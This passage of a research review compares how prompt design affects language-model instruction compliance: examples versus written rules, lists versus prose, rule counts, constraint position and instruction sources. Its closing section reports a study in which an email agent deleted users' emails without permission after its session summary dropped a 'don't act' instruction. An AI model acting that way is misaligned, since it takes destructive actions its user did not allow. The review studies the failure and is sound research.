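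Most models did better with the written rule. GPT-4o mini answered 71.4% of the questions correctly from the rule alone and 47.3% from 512 examples. GPT-5 was an exception, with 83.7% from the rule and 87.7% from 512 examples, but it needed a lot of them. With eight examples it scored 73.7%. (A model that ignored the changes and used ordinary arithmetic would get about 20%, because some answers happen to stay the same.)

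O'Brien and colleagues then checked whether wrong answers followed an unintended rule that fitted every example the model had seen. Counting such answers as correct raised GPT-5's score by 59 points with a single example, but made almost no difference with 16 or more, because few alternative rules still fitted.

The studies of prompts use far fewer than 16 examples. MulDimIF used three pairs and Bohr used two functions. With so few examples and no stated rule, a model may reasonably infer the wrong one.

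More examples remove the ambiguity, but the model still has to spot the pattern. One of the altered rules reversed the digits of every number. Qwen2.5 72B got 24.9% of these questions right after 512 examples, and 85.3% when the prompt also stated the rule. It could evidently carry out the reversal but often failed to notice it.

#### Complying without knowing the rule

A model can sometimes follow a rule without identifying it from the examples. If every sample answer obeys a 50-word limit, an answer no longer than the longest sample will obey it too. However, the model's answers may be shorter than necessary. If three samples had random lengths between 1 and 50 words, the longest would average about 38 words, so a model that never exceeded that length would typically leave about a quarter of the limit unused.

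Imitating examples works just as well for constraints that look the same in every answer, such as capital letters, JSON or a fixed template. It fails when the requirement changes from one request to the next, as a required keyword usually does, so that kind of constraint has to be in the request itself.

Some evidence suggests that models process examples and instructions differently. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) uses function vectors, patterns of internal activity that researchers extract while a model does a task and can later add back to make it do that task again. Vectors from examples and from instructions depended on different but partly overlapping components of the model, and using both kinds together had complementary benefits. This is consistent with the finding that a rule and an example together work better than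 either alone, although the paper studied whole tasks, not constraints on the output.

### When adding examples backfires

Adding examples to written instructions does not help every model. In *From Reviews to Requirements*, Sakib, Akhand and colleagues (2026) asked three models to turn 1,000 app reviews into user stories, which are one-sentence descriptions of what a software user wants. The stories had to follow the template "As a [role], I want [feature] so that [benefit]". Every prompt contained written instructions, and some added one or two worked examples.

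About half of GPT-3.5 Turbo's stories departed from the template when the prompt had no examples, and almost none did when it had two. Gemini 2.0 Flash made few mistakes without examples and even fewer with them. Mistral 7B, the smallest of the three models, departed from the template more often with examples. One of the researchers judged all 9,000 stories by hand, so the exact counts depend on that person's judgment, but the contrast between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral is large.

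Small size doesn't explain every failure. Dwivedi and Soni had five models sort 200 news articles into four categories and reply with only the category name. They added between zero and eight examples and scored the answers on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | No examples | 1 example | 2 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
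| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, gained the most from one example and lost nearly all of that gain with eight. Llama 3.3 70B scored best of all without examples and got worse with any number of them.

These scores mix correctness with compliance. Dwivedi and Soni's original checker rejected many of Llama 3.3 70B's replies because the category was inside a longer sentence. The table shows the scores from a looser checker, and the drop remains, so format alone can't explain it. One or two examples can't cover four categories, which might push a model towards the categories shown. That would not explain why eight examples also lowered the score.

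In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026), the same model's accuracy fell from 58.3% without examples to 55.9% with them. Blocking its attention to the examples just before it answered raised accuracy to 59.3%. The differences are small and come from a compressed version of the model, but they suggest that the content of the examples lowered accuracy, not the extra length.

#### Layout and contradictions

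Some of the harm may come from how a prompt presents its examples. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested small models on school science questions. Llama 3.2 3B scored 88% without examples. It scored between 37% and 78%, depending on the prompt's wording, when two solved questions appeared in the same message as the new one. It scored 89% when the same two questions appeared as earlier turns of the conversation. Two other small models also lost accuracy with the single-message layout and gained with separate turns. Researchers who test only one layout could therefore conclude that examples are harmful when the real problem is that the model can't tell where they end.

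Contradictory examples are a more obvious danger. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) found that models may abandon an instruction and follow the examples if enough of them contradict it. Scores on standard tests of ability poorly predicted which models would do so. A developer who changes a rule in a long prompt but leaves the old examples in place could run into this problem.

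An earlier benchmark, *FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), also used misleading examples. Examples are one of its five types of constraint, and it makes these prompts harder by adding "noise" examples to test whether a model still follows the correct pattern (*Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models*, 2025). "Example constraint" therefore means something different in *FollowBench* than in AGENTIF, where the model is meant to follow all the samples.

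For simple format rules, examples may help only modestly on average. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025), three examples improved the scores of 15 of 20 models, but the gains were inconsistent and not statistically significant.

### Do examples help reasoning models?

Reasoning seems to help models follow a written rule more than it helps them infer one from examples. In Piao and colleagues' tests, reasoning mode raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's compliance from 91.9% to 98.7% when the prompt contained only the rule. When the prompt contained only examples, compliance was 78.8% with reasoning and 80.7% without, a difference that could be due to chance. When the prompt contained both, the model complied almost every time in either mode.

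*The Curse of CoT* (2025) suggests why reasoning doesn't help more with examples. The text a model writes before its answer separates the answer from the examples, which may weaken their influence. When the researchers moved that reasoning before the examples, so that the answer directly followed them, performance improved substantially.

*From Harm to Help* (2025) found that worked solutions made five reasoning models less accurate on difficult mathematics and science questions. Those solutions were long chains of reasoning, however, and the test measured correctness, not compliance with instructions. A short sample answer that shows the required format is very different, and the three Qwen3 models tested in MulDimIF still did best with examples when reasoning was on.

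With enough examples, a strong reasoning model can infer rules well. In the altered arithmetic tests, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 73.7% with eight examples to 83.8% with 64, about the same as with the written rule. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, scored highest of any model on AGENTIF's example constraints.

The type of training may matter as much as the reasoning itself. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, met 55.4% of AGENTIF's plain constraints, almost the same as the ordinary Llama 3.1 70B. It met only 69.2% of the example constraints, against 84.3% for the ordinary model. It was also one of two models in MulDimIF that did not do best with examples. Training on another model's reasoning may have made it less likely to imitate examples in the prompt, but this can't be a general rule, because the smaller 8B version did do best with examples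 in MulDimIF.

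## Does a list work better than running prose, and does the number of rules change the answer?

MulDimIF's 5-point advantage for lists came from two sets of prompts with different questions, which may partly explain the gap. A fairer test would give models the same rules as a list and as prose, then check whether they obey. Few studies do this. The most direct, *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), found no general advantage for lists. The number of rules mattered far more. With 80 or more, almost no answer obeyed them all in any format.

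### The same rules in four formats

Eliav asked five models to write a short essay under 10, 20, 40, 80, 120 or 160 rules. Five rules appeared in every prompt: a range for the word count, an exact number of paragraphs, a required first word, a required closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest named words that the essay had to include or avoid. Code checked whether each essay followed each rule.

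The rules came in one of four formats:

- bullet points in Markdown, which uses symbols such as asterisks to mark headings, bullets and bold text
- plain lines, with the same line breaks but no symbols
- prose, with no line breaks
- a table

Bullets and plain lines both count as list placement because each rule has its own line. Prose is close to embedded placement, except that the rules stay together in one block, separate from the request for the essay. Most embedded samples in MulDimIF also kept their constraints in separate sentences, which makes prose and embedded placement more alike.

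Each model wrote 20 essays for every combination of format, number of rules and location (the system prompt or the user's message), which makes 960 essays per model. The table shows the share that obeyed every rule, with all formats and both locations combined:

| Model | 10 rules | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 or 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
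| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

At 80 rules, only four of the 800 essays were perfect, three by Gemini and one by Qwen 27B. At 120 and 160 rules, none of the 1,600 essays were perfect.

Having more rules to break explains only part of this fall. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed all ten rules 93.8% of the time. If each further batch of ten had been as easy as the first, it would have written a perfect essay 77% of the time with 40 rules (0.938⁴) and 60% of the time with 80. The actual rates were 24% and 0%. The later batches should even have been easier, since they contained only rules about single words.

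Eliav also scored the five permanent rules separately, and perfect compliance with them had fallen to the same floor by 80 rules. The models had usually followed them when there were only five others, so the extra rules must have interfered. Length is one likely reason. If half of the added rules at the highest rule count were words to include, a short essay would have to fit in nearly 80 required words and stay within its word range.

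### Lists against prose

Eliav gives exact scores for prose at 40 and 80 rules. The next table shows how many points higher or lower each model's constraint-level accuracy was with a list than with prose. The figures for bullets were calculated for this report from two of Eliav's comparisons.

| Model | Bullets, 40 rules | Bullets, 80 rules | Plain lines, 40 rules | Plain lines, 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
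| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.9 | −0.9 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.6 | +1.6 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| Qwen 27B | +0.8 | −1.7 | −0.8 | −1.1 |
| Qwen 35B | −2.2 | −2.1 | −0.8 | +0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +17.4 | +15.8 | +18.1 | +10.7 |

For four of the five models, listing the rules instead of writing them in prose made almost no difference. The largest gap was 2.2 points, and it favored prose. Each score came from only 40 essays, so gaps of that size could easily be due to chance.

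Gemini is the exception, but its 18-point drop with prose probably didn't come from trouble finding rules in a paragraph. Eliav found that many of the affected answers contained no essay, only the end of what looked like the model's hidden check of the rules. If seven or eight of 40 answers failed every rule, that would be enough to cause the drop. Gemini also scored 15 points lower with tables than with plain lines at 80 rules, even though a table separates the rules as clearly as a list does. These results are a good reason not to give Gemini long blocks of rules in prose or tables, but they aren't evidence that prose makes rules harder to follow in general.

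#### Does this contradict MulDimIF?

It is not clear that a list works better than running prose, or that the answer depends on the number of rules. MulDimIF's 5-point gap was in prompt-level accuracy, and the gap per constraint was only about 2 points. Eliav's experiment is too small to detect a difference like that reliably. At ten rules, the five models together wrote 200 essays in each format, and about 80% were perfect. The two formats would have to differ by about 8 points to rule out chance, by the standard error formula used for MulDimIF.

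The two studies also tested different numbers of rules. MulDimIF's prompts had between one and eight constraints, while Eliav started at ten and gives exact figures for prose only at 40 and 80. Lists could still have a small advantage in prompts with a few rules. Eliav's results make it unlikely that lists have a large advantage that holds across models.

#### More rules, same answer

There is little sign that lists help more as the number of rules grows, although a single rule should be harder to pick out of a long paragraph than a short one. The exception is Gemini's failures, which Eliav saw only at 40 rules and above. Going from 40 rules to 80 shifted results towards bullets for two models and towards prose for three.

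Eliav compared bullets with plain lines at all six rule counts. Averaged over the five models, the difference was never much more than a point. Claude Haiku did better with bullets, by 0.8 points at ten rules and 2.1 at 160. Qwen 35B went the other way and ended up 4.8 points worse with bullets.

At around 80 rules, no format gets models to obey every rule. Eliav suggests redesigning the prompt at about 40, for instance by splitting the rules across several steps. Some developers will want to act sooner, since even Claude Sonnet 5 broke at least one rule in a quarter of its essays when given 20.

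#### System prompt or user's message

For most models, moving the rules had a larger effect than reformatting them, but the direction varied by model. At 160 rules, putting them in the user's message instead of the system prompt raised constraint-level accuracy by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for Qwen 35B. It lowered accuracy by 8.7 points for Gemini and 1.8 for Qwen 27B, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. According to Eliav's fitted curves, Gemini's steep decline also began at about 46 rules when they were in the user's message, compared with 82 when they were in the system prompt.

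Eliav treats the difference as statistically significant for all four models that changed, which is probably too confident. Each score comes from 80 essays, and a gap of 1.8 points is significant only if all 12,800 checks on those essays count as independent trials. They aren't independent, because an answer with no essay fails many rules at once. The bigger gaps may well be real, but a developer would have to test both locations to know which suits a given model.

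#### How far artificial rules can take us

Few real prompts contain 150 rules about individual words, but many contain rules about manner, such as being polite or not agreeing too readily, which code can't check. Eliav did not test those rules, and there is some evidence that models treat them differently.

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audited a chatbot that led people through reflection activities. The chatbot averaged 3.8 sentences per turn when told only to "avoid long responses", and 2.3 in a second study with an explicit limit of two sentences. It was also told to ask gently challenging questions but did so just 1.2% of the time, and more than half of the participants finished all four activities without being challenged once. The audit did not compare layouts, but putting a rule in a list may not be enough when a model almost never follows it.

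Compliance with even the countable rule, the length limit, fell during a conversation, from 82% of replies early in a session to 62% after the fifteenth turn. Eliav could not have found this decline by testing single essays.

### How quickly compliance falls in running text

Vasileva covers prompts with one to 12 constraints, a range that Eliav mostly skipped. All the prompts were in running text. In one, the model had to write a short essay about renewable energy without the letter "e", in exactly three paragraphs, using no word longer than eight letters and including "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Each constraint had its own sentence after the task.

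Averaged over the 15 models, constraint-level accuracy fell from 71% with one constraint to 29% with 12, with each extra constraint cutting it by about 8% of its previous value. Prompt-level accuracy started at the same 71% but fell faster, to below 4% by nine constraints and 1.4% at 12. The best model, GPT-5.5, dropped below 50% prompt-level accuracy at seven constraints, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

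#### Is that what independent failures would produce?

GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of the constraints in prompts with six. If its failures were independent and equally likely, it would have met all six about 40% of the time (0.858⁶). It did so at least half the time.

The same calculation for the other models predicts where each one should drop below 50%. These predictions are new, and they use the success rates that Vasileva published for each model and number of constraints. A selection:

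| Model | Predicted drop below 50% | Actual drop below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6 constraints | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 4 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 1 |

The prediction is exactly right for 12 of the 15 models. The other three, at the top of the table, all lasted longer than predicted.

They probably did better because their failures were bunched together. A model that refuses to answer or runs out of space tends to break many constraints at once, which leaves more of its other answers intact. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, put its answers between the special tags Vasileva told the models to use only 47% of the time. When the tags were missing, the code checked everything the model had written, including its reasoning, and many constraints failed together.

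Vasileva's own comparison is harder to interpret. In it, the models beat the independent prediction by 26 points with one constraint and by 1 point with 12. But a single constraint has nothing to interact with, so the first gap should be zero. The prediction appears to use each constraint's average success rate across prompts of every size, which is lower than its success rate when it is the only constraint. Vasileva also attributes the apparent advantage to these base rates rather than to anything the models did.

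#### Independent failures, harder constraints

Even if failures are independent, each constraint can become harder to meet as others are added. GPT-5.5 met 98.4% of constraints when given one at a time. When it was given seven at once, its success rate per constraint fell to 83.8%, and it met all seven less than half of the time. If the rate had stayed at 98.4%, it would have met all seven 89% of the time.

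Compliance fell much more for some constraints than for others. Models almost always produced the right number of paragraphs when that was the only constraint, but did so 40% of the time across prompts of all sizes. For including required words, the figures were 98% and 80%, and for avoiding a banned word, 98% and 90%. Compliance fell about twice as fast for constraints on the text's structure as for those on its wording.

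This helps explain why Eliav's models look so much more capable. Nearly all the rules Eliav added were about including or avoiding words, which are among the easiest to keep following. The two studies also tested different models, but ten banned words are plainly easier to follow than ten structural requirements. A safe number of rules for one kind of prompt may therefore be far too many for another.

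The exact percentages may be off because the checking script made mistakes. In an audit of constraints that asked for items in a certain order, about 27% of the sampled failures had the right order in a layout the script couldn't read. The script also passed answers it should have failed. When a prompt required blocks of code, 82% of the answers that passed contained empty blocks.

Every prompt was in running text, so the experiment can't show whether a list would slow the decline. Vasileva concludes that restructuring the prompt doesn't help, but bases this on a test that required models to plan before writing, not on a comparison of layouts.

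### Layout and the quality of the work

More studies have looked at whether layout affects how well a model does a task, which is only indirect evidence about compliance.

*Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) tested four versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same content in plain text, Markdown and the data formats JSON and YAML. The best format varied by model. On a general knowledge test, one GPT-3.5 model scored 59.7% with JSON and 50.0% with Markdown, while a GPT-4 model scored 77.8% with JSON and 81.3% with Markdown.

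The most dramatic result was in programming, where the same GPT-4 model solved 76.2% of the problems when they were in plain text and only 22.0% when they were in JSON. In a newer version of GPT-4, the best and worst formats were less than 4 points apart. He and colleagues picked the best and worst formats after seeing the scores and then tested the gap between them, which makes chance differences look more significant than they are. That can't explain a 54-point gap, but it makes the small gaps less convincing.

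A later programming experiment found very little effect. Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz (2026), in *PromptResponse*, gave GPT-4o 164 Python problems in five versions and ran each version ten times:

| Version of the problems | Programs that passed every test |
|---|---|
| JSON | 90.1% |
| Markdown | 89.0% |
| Original | 88.6% |
| YAML | 87.3% |
| Rewritten by another model | 74.8% |

The first four versions used the same wording in different layouts and scored within 3 points of each other. The fifth was rewritten by a small Mistral model told to make the descriptions clearer, and it scored about 14 points below the original. GPT-4o failed all ten attempts on 18.3% of the rewritten problems, compared with 3.7% of the originals. Rewriting the problems therefore lowered scores far more than changing their layout, but it may also have changed what some problems required, so the drop can't be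 attributed to style alone.

*Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026) compared a list with a paragraph, which neither of these studies did. The team asked seven models to play 137 different physicians and decide which preventive services, such as cancer screening or advice on diet, to discuss with two patients. The system prompt was a single paragraph, a set of bullet points or a mixture of the two. The team reports that all three formats gave similar clinical results, but publishes detailed results only for the mixture.

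"Similar" refers to the medical choices, though, not to whether the models followed instructions. The prompts did contain checkable rules, such as replying in the first person and answering only the current question, so the 2,877 completed surveys could have been a large test of lists against prose. The test would not have been perfectly matched, because the wording also varies. The bullet version forbids any text beyond the final answer, while the corresponding line in the mixed version forbids any wording that differs from the question.

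### The trouble with changing only the layout

Small differences in wording like these can matter a great deal. Maiti and Chowdhury, in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, asked eight small models to sort 4,000 news items into four categories and reply in JSON. They wrote the instructions in four ways, with the same requirements each time. The table shows how often three of the models produced readable JSON:

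| Model | Original wording | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97.1% | 96.0% | 97.5% | 96.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.7% | 14.8% | 27.8% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98.6% | 31.2% | 97.9% | 30.9% |

Mistral's results barely changed across the paraphrases. Llama and Qwen each collapsed under two of them, though not the same two. Both still chose mostly the same news categories, so they had interpreted the task correctly. The 150-token answer limit may explain part of the collapse, since a model that began with an introduction could have run out of tokens before finishing the JSON. Larger models may also vary less. Even so, these swings are many times bigger than the gap between lists and embedded constraints in MulDimIF.

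Lists are hard to compare with prose because turning a list into natural sentences nearly always means rewording it. For MulDimIF, GPT-4o did the rewording and also added explanations. With only one prose version of each prompt, a researcher can't tell whether the layout or the wording caused a difference in the results. A better experiment would use several lists and several paragraphs for the same set of rules to test whether lists still do better when the wording changes.

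## Does it matter where in the prompt a constraint stands?

Position can matter, but there is no single best place for a constraint. In one older model, putting the hardest constraints first instead of last raised compliance by almost 8 points. Tests on newer models mostly find smaller effects, which can favor early or late positions. Long sessions carry a bigger risk, because the software may summarize the conversation and leave out the constraint.

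Order also complicates any comparison of listed and embedded constraints. Someone who turns a paragraph into a list may reorder the constraints, and the new order could change the score as much as the new layout does.

### Hard constraints first or last

In *Order Matters*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) compared prompts that gave the same constraints in different orders. They attached ten different sets of seven constraints to each of 200 tasks and arranged every set in 12 orders, which made 24,000 prompts. They drew the constraints from IFEval's 25 types and used IFEval's code to check the answers.

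The team ranked the constraints by how often models broke them, then described each order with an index:

index = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

A pair of constraints is concordant if the harder one comes first and discordant if the easier one does. For example, three constraints in the order medium, hard, easy form three pairs. Medium and hard both come before easy, so two pairs are concordant. Medium comes before hard, so the third pair is discordant. The index is (2 − 1)/3, or one third. An order that runs from hardest to easiest scores 1, and the reverse scores −1.

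Zeng and colleagues tested each order in two ways. In one, the model received the task and all seven constraints in a single message. In the other, it received the task first and then one constraint per turn, and only its final answer counted. The table shows compliance for LLaMA3-8B, with the types of constraint in the paper's order from hardest to easiest:

| Constraint type | One message, easy first | One message, hard first | Turn by turn, easy first | Turn by turn, hard first |
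|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 27.5% | 30.0% | 62.6% | 44.1% |
| Language | 28.2% | 67.1% | 64.0% | 70.9% |
| Punctuation | 23.3% | 53.1% | 54.2% | 69.6% |
| Format | 71.1% | 78.0% | 21.6% | 81.4% |
| Keywords | 68.6% | 77.2% | 57.8% | 85.1% |
| Letter case | 49.6% | 59.2% | 62.5% | 64.4% |
| Start and end | 62.9% | 57.4% | 10.8% | 72.6% |
| Content | 81.2% | 74.6% | 16.6% | 87.2% |
| Constraint-level accuracy | 53.30% | 60.95% | 44.47% | 70.74% |
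| Prompt-level accuracy | 1.95% | 3.50% | 0.75% | 4.00% |

In a single message, constraint-level accuracy rose from 53.30% with the easiest constraints first to 60.95% with the hardest first. Compliance with language constraints, such as answering only in German, more than doubled. Compliance fell for constraints on how the answer starts and ends and for content constraints, such as adding a postscript.

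Most of these results fit the idea that the model followed constraints more reliably when they came earlier. In the hard-first order, language constraints moved towards the front and were followed more often, while content constraints moved towards the back and were followed less often. Hard constraints also had more room to improve, so the average went up. But position can't explain everything, because letter-case constraints are among the easier ones and were still followed more often in the hard-first order.

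The 7.65-point gain is the difference between the two extreme orders. With the constraints in mixed order, the model scored about 57%, so a developer who moved the hard ones to the front of an arbitrary list might gain 4 points. Even then, the model would almost never meet all seven constraints.

#### Why the same order wins in a conversation

When the constraints arrived one at a time, hard-first order scored 26 points higher, but for nearly the opposite reason. The model was best at obeying the constraints it had received most recently. It met 87.2% of content constraints when they tended to come last and 16.6% when they tended to come first. It also met length constraints more often when they came near the end, as they did in easy-first order.

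This is probably because the model rewrites its answer at every turn and can undo earlier work. A postscript added in the second turn may be gone by the sixth, and material added for later requests may push the answer over a word limit. The model is less likely to accidentally drop an instruction to write in German, since the draft is already in German.

So anyone who adds constraints during a conversation should repeat the fragile ones in the last message. Collecting them all in one list may be simpler, but the table doesn't show that it is more reliable. When the hard constraints came first, LLaMA3-8B scored higher if they were given turn by turn than in one message, but it scored lower when the easy ones came first.

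#### Order and layout

All six models tested date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures are mostly of historical interest. The effect also varied by model. When all the constraints came in a single message, Qwen2.5 7B had a gap of about 5 points between the extreme orders, and the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 did clearly better with hard-first order only when there were nine constraints.

In MulDimIF, lists had an advantage over embedded text of only about 2 points per constraint, much less than the gap between LLaMA3-8B's best and worst constraint orders. Order could account for some of that advantage if GPT-4o tended to arrange constraints differently when it wrote lists than when it wrote sentences. A fair test would keep the order the same in both forms.

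### Early or late in a long list

MOSAIC, the benchmark by Purpura and colleagues, examines the position of constraints in longer lists. Each of its 4,000 prompts asks for a short business text, such as a marketing email or internal memo, and lists one to 20 constraints in random order.

Four of the seven models (two Llama models, Qwen3 8B and DeepSeek-R1 8B) obeyed constraints near the top of the list more often than those near the bottom. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mixtral obeyed later ones more often. Purpura and colleagues suggest that architectural differences may explain this, but they could not check because the designs of Claude and Gemini are secret.

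The apparent preference for early constraints may not be real. The score for position 1 comes from lists of every length, but the score for position 18 comes only from lists of at least 18 constraints, and nearly all the models did worse on long lists.

Suppose a constraint's position has no effect on whether a model obeys it, but the model meets 95% of constraints in lists of up to 15 and 85% in longer ones. If list lengths from 1 to 20 are equally common, the model will score 92.5% at position 1, which every list has, and 85% at position 18, which only the longer lists have. This 7.5-point gap looks like a preference for early constraints but comes entirely from list length. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, two of the models with this apparent preference, also had the largest drops in compliance in long lists.

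List length less easily explains why Claude, Gemini and Mixtral scored higher on later constraints. If these models also did worse with long lists, that would have lowered their scores at late positions.

In their results, though, Claude and Gemini did very well at position 19 and abruptly worse at position 20. It is hard to see why a model would treat two neighboring items so differently. Only about 200 prompts have a twentieth constraint, and the team could not directly balance which constraints landed in which position. The mix matters because Claude avoided contradictions 99% of the time but hit a required reading level only 60% of the time. If a tenth of the items at one position switched from avoiding contradictions to hitting a reading level, Claude's score there would drop by about 4 points.

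#### Comparing lists of the same length

Vasileva controlled for list length by comparing positions only within lists of equal length. Tests on 15 newer models, with the constraints shuffled in every prompt, showed no consistent preference for early or late positions. Position explained less than 0.1% of the variation in compliance.

That figure may understate the effect, because each result is a simple pass or fail and most of the variation has other causes. With five constraints, the correlation between position and compliance was −0.073, which by a rough calculation means that models met the first constraint about 10 percentage points more often than the fifth. With three constraints, the last one had an advantage of 5 or 6 points. The direction kept changing with the number of constraints, so a general rule such as "put important constraints first" is unlikely to hold. These figures also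 combine all 15 models, so opposite effects in different models could cancel out.

An individual model can follow constraints better in some positions than in others. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) shuffled the rules given to GPT-4o mini and separated the effect of position from the effect of the number of rules. The model followed the last rules worst, even though they were closest to the text it had to write.

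*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) tested a rule in five places in the file that holds a coding agent's standing instructions. It found no detectable difference in compliance, although the experiment could have missed a small effect.

None of these tests compared a list with a paragraph, but they suggest that a developer shouldn't choose a list just to move a constraint earlier or later in the prompt, unless tests on the model being used show a benefit.

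### Repeating a constraint near the end

Writing a constraint twice can help if the copies are in different places. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026), nine models translated sentences under a rule about word choice. They followed the rule 75.1% of the time when it appeared once, between the task and the sentence to translate. Two copies in the same spot made no real difference (75.5%), and five slightly reduced compliance (71.7%).

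With one copy in that spot and another after the sentence, compliance rose to 84.2%. With one copy before the task and one after the sentence, it reached 86.6%, and all nine models did better than with two adjacent copies. Most of the benefit seems to come from the copy at the end. The method also made models follow the rule more often when the prompt told them to ignore it, so it is best to remove outdated rules from both places.

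*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) found that constraints on how an answer ends were the most likely to fail when a model also had a demanding task. A revised prompt that set the constraint apart, emphasized it and repeated it at the end restored compliance to between 90% and 100%. The experiment made all three changes at once, so the repetition may not account for all of the improvement. The revised prompt also became unreliable when it contained several constraints.

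Together, these results support stating constraints in the sentences of the request and repeating the crucial ones in a short list at the end. This matters most when a long document sits between the instructions and the answer. The two versions must agree. *ConInstruct* (2025) found that when two constraints conflict, models are more likely to follow the later one, so a mistake in the closing list could override a correct rule above it.

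### Steps in the wrong order

Some prompts require the model to carry out steps in a different order from the one on the page. *RIFT* (Jaffe, Reicin and Choi, 2026) tested an extreme version of this with trivia questions. Each prompt contained 10 to 300 numbered questions, each followed by an instruction naming the question to answer next.

In sequential prompts, the next question was always the one below. In jumping prompts, it was a fixed distance away. With five questions and a distance of two, for instance, the model would have to answer them in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. Both versions used the same questions. The table shows average accuracy, including when the model saw each question on its own:

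| Model | One question at a time | Sequential | Jumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.3% | 17.8% | 4.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.8% | 55.1% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | 67.1% | 34.4% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 55.7% | 27.2% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning | 80.5% | 51.9% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.3% | 40.0% | 2.4% |

Every model did far worse when it had to jump. Depending on the model, between 33% and 60% of the wrong answers were correct answers to a different question in the prompt, so the errors often came from answering the wrong question rather than from lacking the facts.

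The scoring exaggerates the damage. It compares each answer with the one due at that point in the sequence, so a model that skips a single question can get every later answer marked wrong. A model that ignored the jumps and answered in the printed order would get credit for little more than the first question. The average prompt had 155 questions, so one correct answer would score 0.65%. The median score for Qwen3 4B without reasoning was 0.66%, which suggests that it often answered in the printed order.

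Few real prompts contain 155 steps, and most constraints apply to the whole answer, so they have no sequence. When order does matter, the steps should appear in the order the model has to carry them out. Numbering doesn't make up for a bad order, since the jumping prompts were numbered too. This favors a list in the right order over a paragraph that says "but before that, check the date", although Jaffe and colleagues did not test paragraphs.

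### System prompts, project files and tool descriptions

A coding agent reads instructions from the system prompt, the user's message, project files that a software team keeps with its code, descriptions of the agent's tools, and descriptions of its skills (reusable instructions for particular kinds of work).

Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, tested which source an agent follows when two conflict. They put contradictory style rules in two of these places, then swapped the rules. They ran 916 such sessions with nine models and four pairs of rules, and used code to check which rule the agent had followed.

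The system prompt, the project file and the user's message tied for first, with an average rank of 2.22, where 1 is best. Tool descriptions came next at 3.78 and skill descriptions last at 4.56. The user's message comes last in the prompt but did no better than the system prompt or the project file, so the kind of source seems to matter as well as the position. The ranking is only a general tendency, since just six of the nine models individually produced exactly this order.

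A rule in a low-ranking place can still work well if nothing contradicts it. In the main benchmark, with 12 models and 60 coding tasks, agents followed 78.6% of the rules in skill descriptions and 73.6% of those in system prompts. They followed only 54.5% of the rules in users' messages, but every rule there asked for something that models don't do by default, while the other places had a mixture. The lower rate therefore doesn't mean that the user's message is a bad place for a rule.

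That difference probably explains only part of the low score. Averaged over the 12 models, agents followed about 72% of all the rules that went against their defaults. The rules in users' messages may have been unusually hard in other ways. A matched test such as Eliav's, where the better location depended on the model, gives more reliable evidence about rules that don't conflict.

Huang and colleagues varied where a rule appeared, and their results are a reason to keep important rules out of tool and skill descriptions if something else might contradict them. They didn't compare rules in lists with rules in sentences, so their results don't help a developer choose between the two.

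### When the session is summarized

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When an agent's session approaches that limit, the software usually has a model summarize the work so far, then replaces the history with the summary. If the summary omits a constraint, the model no longer receives it, however well the user wrote it.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before its context was summarized, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30. The summary dropped the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%). It also did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction (8%).

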